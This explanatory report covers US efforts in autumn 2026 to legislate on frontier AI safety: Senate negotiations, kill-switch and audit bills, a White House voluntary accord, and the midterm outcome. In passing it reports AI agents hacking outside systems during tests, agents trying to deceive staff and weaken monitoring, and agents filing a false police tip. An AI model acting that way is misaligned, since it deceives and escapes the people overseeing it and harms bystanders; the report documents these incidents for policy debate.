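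The senators had not published a text by mid-September, so accounts of the draft came from aides, lobbyists and others close to the talks. According to Reuters, the draft would have given AI developers a legal "duty of care" to take reasonable precautions against harm. The Secretary of Commerce could have asked a company to prove that it was taking them, and sent government auditors to test its products. The government could also have blocked the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could have challenged that decision in federal court. In exchange, states would have lost the power to enforce their own laws on certain AI risks.

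A duty of care could go further than the laws in California and New York, which rely mainly on disclosure, because a careless company could breach it even after publishing everything those laws require. How much further depends on what counts as a reasonable precaution, which Reuters could not find out.

The negotiators argued over who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar said any agreement had to require developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models. Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on Cruz's committee, was not part of the negotiations but made her concerns public on September 9. She opposed a light-touch approach, and opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was too weak, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

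Warner, who was reviewing the draft, complained that much of it dealt with reporting incidents after they happened. "We can't wait to have an incident and then look back", he told Reuters. His description does not fit well with the duty of care and government auditors that others described. He may have seen a different version, or he may have thought those parts too weak to prevent anything.

By September 15, Thune was no longer predicting that the bill would succeed. He called it the right approach but said "we'll see" whether it got any traction. His deputy, John Barrasso of Wyoming, did not expect a vote in the time available and cited other priorities. Several senators told Roll Call that Republicans had not discussed AI regulation in any depth at their policy lunch that day, three days after the heads of the leading companies asked for a slowdown.

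Two weeks later the talks had stalled. Cruz and Klobuchar both said the committee would not act before the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). "We don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill", Cruz said, so any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session, which he said frustrated him.

### Hawley and Blumenthal's request for a vote

Republican Josh Hawley of Missouri and Democrat Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut already had a published bill, S. 2938. It would have the Energy Department set up a program to test advanced AI and evaluate the risk of serious incidents, including loss of control.

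In a letter reported on September 15, they pressed congressional leaders to hold a vote on the bill. They argued that the recent hacking had removed any doubt about the damage AI agents could do, and that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Hawley made the bill sound modest, saying that the administration was already doing some of this testing informally and that he wanted "to put a little more process around it".

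The letter could not force a vote. Thune controlled the schedule and was still writing and negotiating his own bill, so he had little reason to give this one floor time. The Senate left for the campaign without voting on it.

In a *Washington Post* op-ed on September 29, Hawley again argued that AI models should undergo mandatory testing before release for national security reasons. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) attributed this view to "at least one Republican", which suggests that few others in his party had said the same.

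### Kennedy's kill switch, September 16

Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana said a larger AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterms and probably in the lame-duck session too (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*). On the evening of September 16, he asked for unanimous consent to advance a much smaller bill, the AI Emergency Button Act.

The bill would have required anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to build in a kill switch, but the model's developer would decide when to use it. This was weaker than the House's AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown. Kennedy was worried about recursive self-improvement, which he said could in the worst case put a model beyond effective human control. A switch held only by the developer would help in that situation if the developer noticed the danger in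 time and was willing to turn off its own product.

Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. He argued that Congress should understand the technology better before imposing broad requirements, and that an open-ended mandate could affect search engines and medical software. "Are doctors going to have to build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis?" he asked, according to A News. He offered to set up a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI and possible safeguards. Kennedy refused because he thought another study would only cause more delay.

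Kennedy admitted that his bill was imperfect but said that lawmakers would otherwise never get off their "ice cold, lazy butts", according to The New York Sun's *Rand Paul Spikes Kennedy’s Bill To Mandate AI ‘Kill Switches’*. The next day, Paul told reporters that it would be "crazy" to regulate a whole industry in one day on the Senate floor, according to Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026).

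Paul's complaint about the procedure is stronger than his example of a doctor using prescription software. Passing the bill that way would have skipped committee work, amendments and almost all debate. But Kennedy described a duty on the companies that develop advanced models, so the doctor would not have had to build anything. The example would apply only if the bill defined "advanced" loosely enough to cover ordinary medical software.

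Dislike of federal mandates explains Paul's objection better than a wish to protect the industry or the president. In 2025 he had opposed the moratorium that the largest technology companies wanted on state AI laws, and had voted against Trump's budget bill.

### Warner's AI Safety Board, September 29

The Democrats made their attempt on September 29, five weeks before the election and in the Senate's last week before recess. Mark Warner of Virginia asked for unanimous consent to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, which he had introduced with Brian Schatz of Hawaii and Andy Kim of New Jersey, according to PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*. The bill was so new that it did not yet have a number.

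It would have set up an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with the power to set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Developers of frontier models would have had to:

- give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before release
- put a safety plan in place
- report safety and security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if they posed an imminent threat to national security.

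Warner had introduced a different bill earlier in the year, the Secure A.I. Development Act. It would have required developers to give the National Security Agency a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, at least 21 days before release. Companies that failed to comply would have faced fines of at least $100,000 a day (PolicyRisk, *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*, 2026). The bill defined a frontier model by how well it could perform dangerous tasks, either as built or after modification (Office of Senator Warner, 2026). Most other frontier AI bills define one by computing power or cost, an approach Governor Newsom criticized when he vetoed SB 1047.

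Warner told the Senate that the September bill was "as pared down as possible", but it gave the government more than twice as long to review each model as his earlier bill had. It also went further than an order Trump had signed in June, which suggested that companies share their latest models for a 30-day review before release, according to Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal*. The bill extended the review to 45 days and, more significantly, made it compulsory.

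Warner had told Reuters two weeks earlier that talk of human extinction was "over the top", but that he worried about swarms of AI agents taking over a bank, a water system or a hospital. Schatz asked the Senate whether companies "rolling toward the biggest IPOs in human history" would regulate themselves at the expense of their share price. The heads of several of those companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump at the White House that day.

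Cruz objected. Roll Call reported four reasons:

- The bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department. He wanted a role for "independent judges".
- Federal standards also had to deal with what he called the "burgeoning patchwork of state laws".
- The United States was in an economic and ideological race with China.
- Congress should not legislate "hastily or in a closed manner", and a strong AI law needed both parties.

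Cruz's first two reasons match what he sought in his own negotiations. The draft he was negotiating also gave the Commerce Department considerable authority, including the power to send in auditors, so he and Warner disagreed mainly about who could overrule the department. His complaint about haste was fair, since senators had barely had time to read Warner's bill. But Cruz was negotiating his own bill in private, and all three sponsors of Warner's bill were Democrats partly because so few Republicans would support mandatory rules.

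Warner said on October 1 that he would keep pushing the bill and expected Congress to be away until after the election (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Schatz wanted the Senate to return early if AI caused a catastrophe before November 3, and otherwise to take up the subject in the lame-duck session.

### Why they tried unanimous consent

One objection was enough to stop either bill. According to The New York Sun's *This Republican Senator Wants AI Labs To Create Their Own ‘Kill Switch’*, Kennedy said before his attempt that he was unsure whether anyone would object, although his bill already faced resistance from both parties. He had little to lose, because a request takes a few minutes of floor time and does not need the support of a committee chair or the majority leader. Such requests can also succeed. Before it left, the Senate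 passed two other Warner bills, on health care cybersecurity and customer service at the tax agency, probably by the same route.

A failed request can still be politically useful, because an opponent has to object publicly on the floor. Warner was running for a fourth term that November and could tell voters that he had tried to pass an AI safety bill and that a Republican had stopped him. He probably also believed in the bill, since he had been working on the subject for months.

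A blocked request shows only that at least one senator objected. Paul's objection would have blocked the request whether all 99 other senators supported Kennedy or 60 of them agreed with Paul. Senators who stay silent may still oppose a bill and prefer to let a colleague take the blame for stopping it. Unlike the 99–1 vote against the moratorium in 2025, the two requests left no record of where the other senators stood.

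Senators disagreed about how much support there was for action. Warner said every member he had talked to, in either party, thought Congress needed to move. Kennedy told Fox News that there was "no appetite in my caucus to do anything". Both may have been right, because a senator can agree that Congress should act and still oppose every bill that comes up. In the House, Don Beyer of Virginia, who supported several AI bills, thought they had enough votes to pass and called the problem "very much a leadership issue". Roll Call found that no bill had a critical mass of support in mid-September. Nothing later in the month suggests that any of the four measures had the 60 votes needed to overcome a filibuster.

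### Why nothing passed

Disagreement over what a law should contain was probably the main obstacle in the Senate. Even if senators had agreed on a bill, Johnson's refusal to act would have stopped it in the House, and Trump's opposition made it easier for Johnson to refuse. The short calendar made both problems worse but did not cause either.

The four measures differed on a basic question, which was who should be in charge:

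| Measure | Sponsors or negotiators | Main requirement | Who would be in charge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Kennedy (Republican) | A kill switch in advanced models | The developer |
| Draft bill, not yet introduced | Thune and Cruz (Republicans), Klobuchar (Democrat) | Reasonable precautions against harm | The Secretary of Commerce, with a role for federal courts |
| S. 2938 | Hawley (Republican), Blumenthal (Democrat) | Federal testing of advanced AI | The Energy Department |
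| AI Risk Management and Security Act | Warner, Schatz and Kim (Democrats) | Safety plans, and access to models 45 days before release | A new board in the Commerce Department |

A compromise bill could require both a kill switch and government testing. State laws were harder to agree on. Cruz wanted a federal bill to deal with them, and Cantwell would not accept that in exchange for weak federal rules. Any concession on state laws would therefore have changed how strong a federal standard the other side demanded. The FRONTIER Act had run into the same dispute in the House.

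Lack of time better explains why Kennedy and Warner tried a shortcut than why no bill passed. The Senate sat for more than two weeks after Amodei's essay, and overcoming a filibuster takes about a week. Thune, the leader who controlled the schedule, was helping to write the bill and could probably have found the floor time if he had had an agreed text on September 14. The calendar did remove the pressure of a deadline, because everyone knew the House would soon leave and could not take up a Senate bill before the election.

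The House passed a less divisive AI bill, the Ratepayer Protection Act, on the day Paul blocked Kennedy. By September 28, a "relatively toothless" measure on electricity costs was the only AI action Congress could plausibly take before the election, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

Congress has moved much faster in some emergencies. AP cited the 2008 rescue of the financial system and the response to COVID-19, both of which came after serious damage had begun. "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment," Warner said. In September 2026, lawmakers had a hacking incident and frightening predictions to respond to.

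Trump's opposition had a less direct effect. He said on September 14 that existing law already gave the government enough power over AI companies, which Reuters took as a sign that he would not sign new rules. Republicans who voted for a bill could anger him and still not get a law if he vetoed it. That gave them a good reason to avoid the subject, which fits Kennedy's remark about his caucus. But Thune kept negotiating after Trump spoke, and Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who was retiring, openly rejected the word "hoax". Paul had his own reasons to object. Trump's view therefore cannot fully explain the Senate's failure, although it helps explain why Johnson was so comfortable doing nothing.

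Evidence that Democrats were stalling is weaker for September than for the early summer. In June, according to Semafor, many Democrats preferred to wait until after the election, when they might have more control over the final bill. In September they publicly called for faster action. House Democrats wanted to delay the recess, Warner wanted a law by the end of the year, and Klobuchar was still negotiating. Some of these demands carried little risk, because a party can call for a vote knowing that the other side will refuse. Solender reported that Ted Lieu was also already asking Democratic leaders to create a bipartisan select committee on AI if they won the House.

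Democrats expected to win a majority, which probably affected the terms they would accept more than their willingness to talk. A party that expects to write the next bill has less reason to give up state laws to pass this one. Nobody in the talks said this publicly, however, and Cantwell would have had reason to object to weak federal standards in any year. Republicans blocked both requests on the floor, so Democratic reluctance could at most have slowed the talks between Cruz and Klobuchar.

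## The White House accord and the arguments against binding rules

On September 29, 2026, the day Ted Cruz blocked Mark Warner's safety bill in the Senate, President Trump and six technology executives signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. Trump had changed his tone several times in four months. In June he invited companies to let the government test their most capable models, in mid-September he called fears about AI a hoax, and two weeks later he endorsed outside audits. He opposed binding rules the whole time. Most of the reasons he and his allies gave are stronger arguments against halting AI development than against requiring audits or incident reports.

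### The June executive order

On June 2, five months before the midterm elections, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Seventeen months earlier, he had revoked Biden's AI order, which required developers to submit reports (PPC Land, *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*).

Trump's version is voluntary. Federal agencies develop a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models". A developer can ask for that decision, then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before sharing it with "trusted partners" that the company and the government choose together. The partners get early access partly to help protect critical infrastructure. Under a clause Trump added,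 none of this authorizes a compulsory licensing or approval system.

The test covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify on that ground. The order also deals with models that are about to be released, but some of the danger arises earlier. Dave Kasten, a policy commentator quoted in Transformer, noted that Anthropic had used its Mythos model internally for about a month before the government knew of it. In July, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face during a test, which a pre-release review would probably not have prevented.

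Even so, the law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), called the order the administration's first direct engagement with testing frontier models before release. The order divided Trump's advisers. Transformer reported that Trump pulled it at the last minute in late May, and that Chief of Staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross revived it despite David Sacks's opposition. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the May draft allowed the government up to 90 days of access, while some in the industry wanted 14.

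Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, objected that the order was "clearly teeing up the infrastructure for a model licensing regime". The clause against licensing makes that unlikely under Trump, but a later Congress could make the same tests compulsory.

### From "hoax" to a White House lunch

On September 14, seven weeks before the election, Trump attacked the warnings in six social media posts, according to Outlook India's *'Russia, Russia, Russia' Hoax*. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had called for slower development two days earlier. Trump called the idea of AI "destroying Humanity" a hoax and described efforts to limit the technology as part of a "SICK conspiracy". He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president.

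Trump also boasted that his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things, according to Business Standard's *Sick conspiracy against AI, data centres*. He did not apologize for making Anthropic suspend its best models in June. The boast is hard to reconcile with the word "hoax", because a president would not need to stop an AI company from doing imaginary harm. It makes more sense if Trump objects less to government power over AI companies than to rules that would limit how he uses it.

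A softer approach was already in preparation. The Indian Express' *‘A sick conspiracy’* (2026) reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson expected Trump to meet the companies' leaders soon to discuss how to divide responsibility for safety between the companies and the government. Trump had a private dinner with Amodei on September 27. He secured the accord two days later at a lunch with nearly two dozen executives.

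In *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, Eastland attributed the change to how politically charged AI had become before the election. The timing supports this, since the election was five weeks away and Quinnipiac had just published its poll on AI guardrails. Trump also told reporters that the executives had agreed to make data centers more popular by giving money to local schools or reducing energy costs. But the hacking incidents and the companies' own calls for oversight would have pressured a president in any year.

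### The terms of the accord

The accord's full title is "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Trump signed it alongside Amodei, xAI's Elon Musk, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Google's Sundar Pichai and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos came to the lunch but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

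Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the one-page text. It calls for "four layers of controls and audits":

- Internal controls. The company monitors its models' capabilities and behavior during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and makes sure that they do not hack other systems.
- An internal team. Its staff check that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
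- An outside auditor or evaluator. This body independently assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
- A board committee. Independent directors receive reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and make sure that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. One sentence concerns legislation: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations."

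Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, but it has no legal force and sets no penalties. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it also does not establish a government-appointed auditor or a common way of testing. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor and agree with that auditor on what to test. The wording that Republic World quotes does not require the company to publish the findings or send them to the government.

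The phrase "operating as intended" also means that an auditor could approve weak controls, as long as they worked the way the company had designed them. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would have a licensed evaluator judge whether the largest developers' safety plans were good enough.

| | June order | September accord | FRONTIER Act (not passed) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who examines the models or safeguards | Federal agencies, if the developer agrees | An outside body that the company chooses | A yearly auditor and, for the largest developers, a licensed evaluator |
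| Main dangers | Cyberattacks | Cyber, biological and chemical threats; models that hack other systems | Weapons, cyberattacks, serious crimes by unsupervised models, loss of control |
| Must developers report incidents to the government? | No | No | Yes, within 72 hours |
| Maximum ordinary civil penalty | None | None | $1 million a day for each violation |

### What was new in it

The companies gave up little, because they already did some of these things or had promised to, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Eastland reports that several of them, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had already committed to independent evaluators. Some of the others may have been promising outside evaluation and an independent board committee for the first time. The line about hacking responded to recent events.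 Infosecurity Magazine noted that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed that models reached beyond their test environments.

Trump's position changed more. His March framework for Congress did not mention outside audits, and officials distrusted the groups most likely to carry them out, but he later signed a document that called for such audits.

### Substitute for a law, or preparation for one?

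In the short run the accord served as a substitute for binding rules. On the morning of the lunch, Trump promised never to "stifle" AI and rejected calls for guardrails. Basu (2026) wrote in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the accord made self-regulation Washington's response to a series of alarming safety failures. Sacks declared that the companies were "accepting responsibility", while Amodei called the accord only "a start". The accord also gave Johnson, who was at the White House that day, another reason not to schedule a vote on a safety bill. But no bill was about to pass, because the House had already left to campaign and the main Senate talks had stalled.

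The accord could still make a later law easier to pass. Republicans who vote to require outside audits can now point to Trump's endorsement of them, and the companies that signed would find it awkward to call such audits unworkable. But the sentence about codifying the steps sets no date, and a law that only copied the accord would demand less than the FRONTIER Act. The accord has probably made some kind of audit law more likely but a strict one harder to justify to Republicans, who can say they are willing to enact only what the president signed.

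### "Super intelligence" and Clayton's task force

A few hours after the lunch, Trump signed another executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). The order directs federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" wherever the law allows. The new term covers the same systems as the existing legal definition of AI, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, and the president's science adviser had 60 days to propose a definition for Congress to enact. Trump had complained that "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake". Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* described the change as an attempt to improve AI's public image.

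The order creates no safety duties, but it blurs the distinction between superintelligence and ordinary AI, which some legislation depends on. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar want to ban "superintelligence", by which they mean systems that match or exceed human abilities or could overpower people. If "super intelligence" also meant ordinary chatbots, their bill would sound like a ban on nearly all AI.

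On October 4, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Its vice chairs are Emil Michael of the Defense Department, Scott Kupor of the federal personnel office and Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission. Both sides of the June dispute are represented, since the members include Wiles and Bessent, and Sacks takes part from outside government. The group will consult consumers, religious organizations, public interest groups and AI companies, according to the Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

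Clayton has 120 days, until around February 1, 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities. The deadline falls about four weeks after Democrats take control of Congress, though the task force can continue its work after that. The task force's charter treats the industry as the main manager of risk, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. The task force will review how the government learns about hacks and other incidents, and recommend better responses "under existing authorities". Clayton is therefore unlikely to ask Congress for binding duties, though his review of incident reporting could show that they are needed.

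### Answering audits with arguments against a halt

Officials often respond to any proposed rule as if it would stop AI development, but audits let development continue, and incident reports need not delay a release. A halt would prevent companies from training or releasing more capable models, either temporarily or, as Sanders wants for superintelligence, permanently.

Clayton rejected a pause in a CNBC interview on September 30, arguing that the United States should not back away while other countries continue, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. His argument is a reasonable answer to Sanders, but the FRONTIER Act contains no general pause, only a power to stop a particular model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Trump likewise answered calls for guardrails by promising not to stifle the technology. The companies'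 leaders added to the confusion by asking for slower development and more oversight at the same time.

### The lead over China

"The risk of not being first is high," Clayton told the Journal. He argued that falling behind adversaries would add to the dangers Americans face, and that leading would make the country better able to deal with those dangers. On this view, people who fear AI should especially want the United States to stay ahead.

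A six-month halt by the United States alone could use up its whole lead over China. In June, Transformer reported an estimate by Neo Research that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, was about three to six months behind the best Western models. China also showed little sign of slowing down, and The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda* reported that Beijing had dismissed Silicon Valley's warnings.

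John Thune, the Republican Senate majority leader, gave the best reply when he told reporters that Congress could put guardrails around the most serious threats "without in any way harming our ability to stay ahead", according to Reuters. He is very likely right about audits and incident reports, since companies can keep working during an audit. Testing before release takes some time, but Trump himself accepted a window of up to 30 days in June. Some safety rules would even protect the US lead, because developers who must secure their models and report thefts are less likely to lose them to China. A stolen model would help a rival far more than an audit would. Chinese companies have stayed close behind despite China's stricter rules.

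Even a halt would not be one-sided if China agreed to it. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, but Trump said afterward that he had not wanted to do anything "because we're leading".

### Growth and the stock market

Trump predicted that AI and data centers would be the "Greatest Economic Development Engine in History" and warned, "Don't kill the Golden Goose!", according to Hindustan Times' *‘Will be bigger than internet’*. There is a serious argument for this view. Spending on data centers has sped up economic growth and lifted the stock market, as Rugaber and colleagues report, so a sudden stop could hurt many people who have never bought AI stocks.

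AI stocks fell after the industry's leaders called for a slowdown. A slowdown would reduce demand for chips and data centers, but an audit would not obviously do so. In the week that Trump signed an accord calling for outside audits, AI-linked technology and chip stocks broadly rose, according to Asianet Newsable. Investors had other reasons to buy, and the audits were voluntary, but nothing suggests that the idea frightened them. The costs would also fall mainly on companies that can afford them, since the FRONTIER Act reserves its strictest requirements for the largest developers.

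Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". They probably don't expect it to. Amodei made an economic case for rules, warning that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Both men have a stake in the debate, though that doesn't show that either is wrong. Amodei's company may benefit from regulation, and The New Republic reports that Trump bought millions of dollars' worth of shares in companies pursuing AI projects.

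### Companies policing themselves

After the lunch, Trump said, "They understand that they have to self-police." Huang and Zuckerberg also stressed that each company is responsible for its own products. Developers know their systems better than any agency does, can change their safeguards within days, and lose customers if their models cause harm. They sometimes do police themselves, as OpenAI did the day before the accord when it stopped the rollout of a new model over safety concerns.

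The main objection to the accord is that a company bears only part of the harm from a catastrophe but all of the losses from falling behind its rivals. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told Rugaber and colleagues that the country needed legal liability, regulation and a change in the competitive race that drives unsafe decisions. A careful company also cannot make a careless competitor follow the accord, and companies that did not sign have promised nothing.

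OpenAI's record supports the objection. According to Basu, The New York Times reported on the day of the accord that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Lau and colleagues report that in October OpenAI described agents that had tried to deceive staff and weaken its monitoring systems, and Anthropic disclosed that its agents had submitted a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police. Some of this behavior may predate the accord, and the companies deserve credit for revealing it. But the public cannot know what other companies have withheld, a problem that mandatory incident reports would address.

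### Existing law

Trump told reporters that "we automatically have regulation with the Department of Justice, the FBI, all of that", according to an earlier version of the same Associated Press (2026) story. Clayton pointed more specifically to consumer-protection and product-liability laws. The government has also used its existing powers. It forced Anthropic to suspend its models in June. In October the FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about security incidents and safeguards, and it later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

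Most of these laws take effect after someone has been harmed. That is acceptable for a faulty product, because the manufacturer can pay compensation, but no company could compensate the victims of an engineered pandemic. Criminal law has a different gap, because the main federal hacking law punishes people who break into computers knowingly or intentionally and is hard to apply when an AI agent does so without anyone's instruction. In the June order, Trump told prosecutors to prioritize cases against people who use AI to commit such crimes, but that does not close the gap.

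The June order also weakens the claim that existing law is enough, because the testing arrangement depends on developers' consent. Trump would not have needed that consent if agencies already had clear authority to examine new models before release. The Anthropic suspension shows that the government can sometimes act forcefully without a new law, but it gives companies little idea what would trigger another suspension.

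### A technology that Congress does not yet understand

Johnson said Congress should not rush AI legislation, and Rand Paul gave a similar reason for blocking a kill-switch bill. Representative Ralph Norman of South Carolina told Reuters that voters wanted guardrails but working through them would "take a lot of time". Their best point is that laws are hard to change and AI is changing quickly. A law can also measure danger poorly, as Governor Newsom said SB 1047 did.

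This is a good reason not to write detailed technical standards into a statute, but a poor one for rejecting incident reports and audits. Congress can require companies to report serious failures without knowing how to prevent them, and the reports and audits would show lawmakers what goes wrong.

Clayton's own comparisons support that reply. He said the government would promote AI and its safety together, as it had with aviation, and compared this to raising capital and protecting investors during his time at the SEC. Both examples involve binding rules. Congress required pilots to have licenses in 1926, when commercial aviation was young, and companies listed on American stock exchanges must publish independently audited accounts.

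### Exaggerated or partisan warnings

Trump claimed that the people warning about AI were the same people who had warned about climate change, and he accused Democrats of promoting the fears. Huang agreed with Trump that people worry too much, and has called the risks overblown. A more careful version of this argument is that nobody has shown that AI is likely to cause human extinction, and that companies benefit when people believe their products are extraordinarily powerful. Even Warner, the Democrat behind one of the September bills, rejected talk of extinction.

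Warner still wanted safety rules. An audit requirement makes sense if there is a modest chance of a very damaging cyberattack, whether or not extinction is likely. And the companies themselves disclosed the hacking incidents.

The charge of partisanship is weaker. Both main House bills on the subject have a Republican lead sponsor, and Thune told Kight, "I do think that the threats are real" (*Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails*, 2026). Anthropic's filing for its stock offering warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Lau and colleagues. Companies list every risk they can think of in such filings to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is weaker evidence than it seems, but it is hard to dismiss as a Democratic campaign message. Trump's own accord names biological and chemical threats among the dangers that companies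 should monitor.

### Bias among outside evaluators

This objection applies to audits in particular. Sacks has called outside assessments "pseudoscience", and Eastland reports that other officials distrusted the likely evaluators because of their ties to effective altruism. Members of that movement try to calculate how to do the most good, and many want to slow AI down because they fear it could cause human extinction. If most qualified evaluators share that view, a law requiring their approval could let a small, unelected group delay products it dislikes. Technical skill alone also cannot settle whether a risk is "acceptable", because the answer depends partly on values.

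As Eastland describes it, the complaint is about the evaluators' associations, not any particular faulty review. Congress could address it by requiring evaluators to publish their methods and disclose conflicts of interest, and by licensing enough of them that no single school of thought dominates. The FRONTIER Act would give the licensing power to the Commerce Department, whose AI center has already met with some of the firms. Evaluators may also be biased in the opposite direction, since a company that chooses and pays its own auditor can replace one that is too strict, and the accord does not address this. Incident reports avoid most of the problem of evaluator bias because the developer writes them.

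### Republicans who disagreed with Trump

On September 14, the day of the "hoax" posts, Thune said of rules for frontier models, "Guardrails there make sense to me" (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI*). Josh Hawley went further and wanted compulsory testing, but Thune had more influence as majority leader. He avoided a direct fight with the president by supporting only guardrails against the gravest threats and insisting that they would not make the country lose its lead.

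On September 23, Thune told Kight that Trump was "not really dug in" against guardrails. Six days later Trump endorsed outside audits, so Thune was at least partly right. But Thune needed a president who would sign a law, and Trump had agreed only to a promise that companies could break without penalty.

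## The November 2026 election and its effect on AI legislation

On November 3, 2026, Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. Voters were angry mainly about prices and President Trump, and there is little sign that fear of an AI catastrophe decided any race. The result still changes what could become law, because from January Democrats will choose which bills get a vote. To enact one, they will need the votes of a few Republican senators, and either Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto.

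By December 1, Democrats had won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, with three undecided, according to Lau and colleagues. They will have 56 Senate seats to the Republicans' 44, counting independents who caucus with them. They won Senate races in Ohio, South Carolina and Texas. They also gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and full control of six more state governments. Full control matters for AI safety because Democrats had it in California and New York when those states passed their frontier AI laws.

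### How much AI mattered to voters

Claims that AI decided votes rest mainly on NBC News's exit poll. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that 23% of voters called the subject "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called it a "major" factor. Many commentators quoted the combined 56% after the election.

The question's wording makes that figure less impressive than it sounds. Voters could call any number of issues crucial, and the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, points out that AI ranked last in several of NBC's exit polls, behind issues such as the cost of living and corruption. Accounts also differ on what the question asked about. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* says "AI and data centers", Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) says "AI data centers", and Nazzaro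 and Frazin say data centers alone. Under any of these wordings, voters worried about electricity bills and voters worried about human extinction could have given the same answer.

Few voters chose AI when they had to name a single issue. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Was this the AI election?*, cite two such polls from October, and Reason cites a third:

| Poll | Question | Result | Source |
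| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NBC News exit poll | How much AI and data centers mattered to the vote for Congress | 23% crucial, 33% major | Nazzaro and Frazin |
| New York Times/Siena | Most important issue in deciding the vote | AI or data centers under 0.5%, the economy 22% | Hashim and colleagues |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Most important problem facing the country | AI 3% | Hashim and colleagues |
| NBC News, before the election | Most important issue facing the country | AI data centers 3% | Reason |
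| Gallup | Ranking of 11 issues | AI and data centers 10th, ahead of climate change | Cato Institute |

After the election, the progressive polling group Navigator Research asked 3,000 midterm voters to pick the five issues that most affected their vote. *The Receipts* (Xu, Tang and Smedley, 2026) reports that 60% chose inflation and the cost of living, 39% chose jobs and the economy, and about a third chose each of health care, Social Security and Medicare, and corruption. AI was not among the leading answers, even though allowing five choices gives a secondary issue a much better chance of being picked.

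Although AI was almost nobody's first concern, Hashim and colleagues found that campaigns behaved as if it could affect the election. In almost half of the key battleground races, the messages that the Democrats' House campaign committee posted for allied groups mentioned AI or data centers. Technology and AI ranked sixth among the subjects of Democratic advertising, just ahead of crime. Most of the advertising on technology and AI concerned tax breaks and electricity, but one advertisement in Montana featured the safety researcher Paul Christiano warning that AI might cause human extinction.

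The votes themselves give weaker support. According to the Cato Institute, voters in Ohio, Texas and Mississippi who called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor were more likely to back the Democrat. But Democrats were already more worried about AI than Republicans were, so this pattern would appear even if the issue changed nobody's vote. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republican voters also opposed a new data center in their area but mostly voted Republican anyway.

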